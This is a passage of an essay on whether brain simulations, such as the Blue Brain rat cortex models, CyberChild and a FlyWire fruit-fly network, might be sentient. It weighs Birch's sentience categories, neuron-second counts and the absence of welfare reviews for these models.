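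- A *sentience candidate* is a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. There must also be enough evidence to work out what could harm it and what precautions would help. Birch includes insects.
- An *investigation priority* falls short of that but needs urgent research. Birch's examples include spiders and nematode worms.
- Everything else is neither, at least for now. Birch puts plants here.

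The Blue Brain column, the V1 models and the CA1 models seem to belong in the last group. Nobody can design a precaution for them without knowing what would harm them. If the column had feelings, for example, it isn't clear whether raising the simulated calcium level would make things better or worse for it. Birch has also suggested that brain organoids should count as sentience candidates if they develop a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, and no model discussed so far has such a brainstem.

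The simulation of the whole mouse cortex is closer to being what Birch calls an investigation priority. On a reasonable reading of Birch, it would become one if researchers connected it to a simulated thalamus, amygdala and brainstem. He also thinks regulation should anticipate technology that doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to decide on a review process before anyone builds that version.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is willing to care about far simpler things. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he asks the reader to imagine two versions of their own brain. He argues that if you couldn't tell from the inside which version you were, both deserve equal moral weight, whatever they are made of. He later came to think this test was inadequate, partly because it is hard to say what "telling" means for a mind that can't speak, move or control its thoughts. A simulated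 V1 is an extreme case of that problem.

Elsewhere he has argued that even quite simple programs might deserve a very small amount of concern. If each second of the Blue Brain column counted for a millionth of a second of a rat's experience, a simulation covering a whole year of activity would count for about 32 seconds of a rat's life. That would matter a little, but the same standard would also give weight to a great deal of ordinary software, and the column would rank low among the candidates for concern.

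Others think concern is misplaced. Chomanski describes an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on information passing between electrical and chemical forms in real neurons. If so, models that simulate only voltages and spikes have no experiences, however large they are. Caution could also increase animal suffering. Ethical review takes time and money, and if it made simulations harder to run than experiments on rats, researchers might use more rats, which almost certainly do feel pain.

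### Animals the simulations might spare

Replacing animal experiments is one of the main attractions of simulation. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which summarises a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect copy of an animal as the ideal lab animal. But Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has pointed out that building accurate simulations will probably require experiments on real animals. The 2015 Blue Brain model depended on slices of rat brain. Anyone can now reuse the model without killing another rat, though someone may test a surprising prediction from it in animals.

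No simulation project seems to have published a count of the animals its model has spared, but even a small chance of sparing an animal can outweigh the risk that a simulation suffers. Suppose a run has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing suffering as bad as a rat would feel in the experiment it might replace. The run reduces expected suffering if its chance of sparing a rat is higher than one in 100,000. A run that replaces no experiment doesn't meet this condition.

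*The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research to some digital minds. The Rs are replacing animals where possible, reducing the number used, and refining procedures to cause less pain. For the existing models, replacement could do more harm than good if it meant going back to experiments on rats. Reduction would only mean avoiding pointless runs, which researchers who pay for supercomputer time already try to do.

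### Counting neurons and seconds

Some people would like a single number for how much experience might be at stake. An obvious candidate is the neuron-second, one neuron simulated for one second. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent dissolved rat brains, counted the cell nuclei and arrived at about 200 million neurons per brain. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one rat-day comes to:

200,000,000 × 86,400 ≈ 17.3 trillion neuron-seconds

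The Blue Brain model with 4.2 million neurons would have to simulate about 48 days of activity to match one day of a rat's brain in neuron-seconds (neurons multiplied by seconds of activity). The column with 31,000 neurons would need between 17 and 18 years. Actual simulations are far shorter. Ten seconds of the larger model come to 42 million neuron-seconds, which a rat's brain reaches in about a fifth of a second. The simulation of the whole mouse cortex would have to cover nearly eight days to match one day of a mouse's 70 million neurons. At 32 seconds of computing for each simulated second, that would take the Fugaku supercomputer about eight months.

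These figures show that a large simulation need not contain an enormous amount of mental life, but they don't measure welfare. About 70 percent of a rat's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and people born without a cerebellum are conscious and feel pain. Weighting every neuron equally would therefore assign most of a rat's welfare to a part of the brain that it could probably lose and still be able to suffer.

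Tomasik also suggests that if a large brain uses many neurons to send a signal that a small brain sends with one, the extra neurons may add nothing to the experience. He discusses a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire in a running electronic brain, and the two halves of each wire go on carrying the same signals. Bostrom thinks the insulator changes how much experience there is, while many others think nothing has changed for that mind. People who disagree about this case will also disagree about how to count neurons.

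Neuron-seconds also don't measure how strong a feeling is or whether it is good or bad. If the column has no experience, running it for 18 years doesn't create any.

### Small models with bodies

Some much smaller designs may deserve more attention than the column because of what they do. In *CyberChild*, Cotterill (2003) described a simulated infant that he built to look for consciousness. It could hear and feel touch, and it controlled simulated muscles to make sounds, feed and empty its bladder. Its "pain receptors" responded to a full bladder, an unchanged nappy, or low blood sugar combined with low milk in its stomach. Its nervous system followed the general circuit plan of a mammal's, but each group of neurons was a single unit that could only be on or off.

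Cotterill hoped to detect consciousness from the infant's behaviour and its ability to learn new reflexes. He had seen no sign of it when he wrote, but he knew of no fundamental reason why it couldn't appear. Sandberg has said that CyberChild worries him. It had only about 21 neurons per brain region, but he considers its network of many regions in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons and almost no body.

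The name "pain receptor" doesn't show that CyberChild felt pain. A car's fuel warning also responds to a low level of something the car needs. But CyberChild had needs that could go unmet, signals that registered this, and actions that could help, which are what matter on theories that tie feeling to regulating a body. The Blue Brain models have none of these features. The reason to doubt that CyberChild felt anything is that its versions of them were so crude.

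Models of the fruit fly are a more serious case. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of nearly all the connections in the brain of one adult female fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a network of point neurons. When they activated the network's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response. Other groups have built detailed simulated fly bodies, and in March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of Shiu's network connected to such a body, which walked, groomed itself and fed.

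The brain model in that video selects from a set of movements, and separate programs carry them out. Shiu's network also lacks learning and most neuromodulation, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates the network. These are large gaps, because dopamine helps a real fly learn what to approach and avoid.

Still, Sandberg's principle fits the fly model much better than it fits any piece of rat cortex. The original is a whole brain, the wiring comes from one individual, and insects are on Birch's list of sentience candidates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch discussed whether a simulated fly or worm would be as sentient as the real one. For the simulated column of rat cortex, the comparison would be with a slice of brain tissue. Although the fly model has only about a thirtieth as many neurons as the larger Blue Brain model, a modest budget for studying the welfare of simulated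 brains would be better spent on flies.

### Whether anyone has reviewed the models' welfare

No simulation project appears to have published an assessment of whether its model could suffer, and animal research committees have no duty to consider the question. Chomanski quotes John Basl's complaint that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight to protect its subjects, and notes that even the main US animal welfare law excludes most laboratory rats and mice. That law is therefore unlikely to protect emulated mice.

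The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and also aimed to simulate the brain, came closest. It had its own ethics and philosophy team. According to Pär Segerdahl, who edits an ethics blog at Uppsala University, Kathinka Evers led the philosophical work and wrote an article with the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai on what simulating a brain would involve. Evers thinks a simulation has to include the brain's constant interaction with a body and a social environment. In the article, she and Dudai ask whether a simulation that included this interaction would be conscious.

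In 2019, Evers, Cyriel Pennartz and Michele Farisco proposed a list of indicators for judging consciousness in animals and machines. Later work turned to medical uses. Slides by Salles (2022) on the ethics of personalised brain models, including those built with The Virtual Brain, concentrate on what the models mean for research and patients. The project raised the question and produced some criteria for answering it, but it doesn't seem to have published the result of applying them to a particular simulation.
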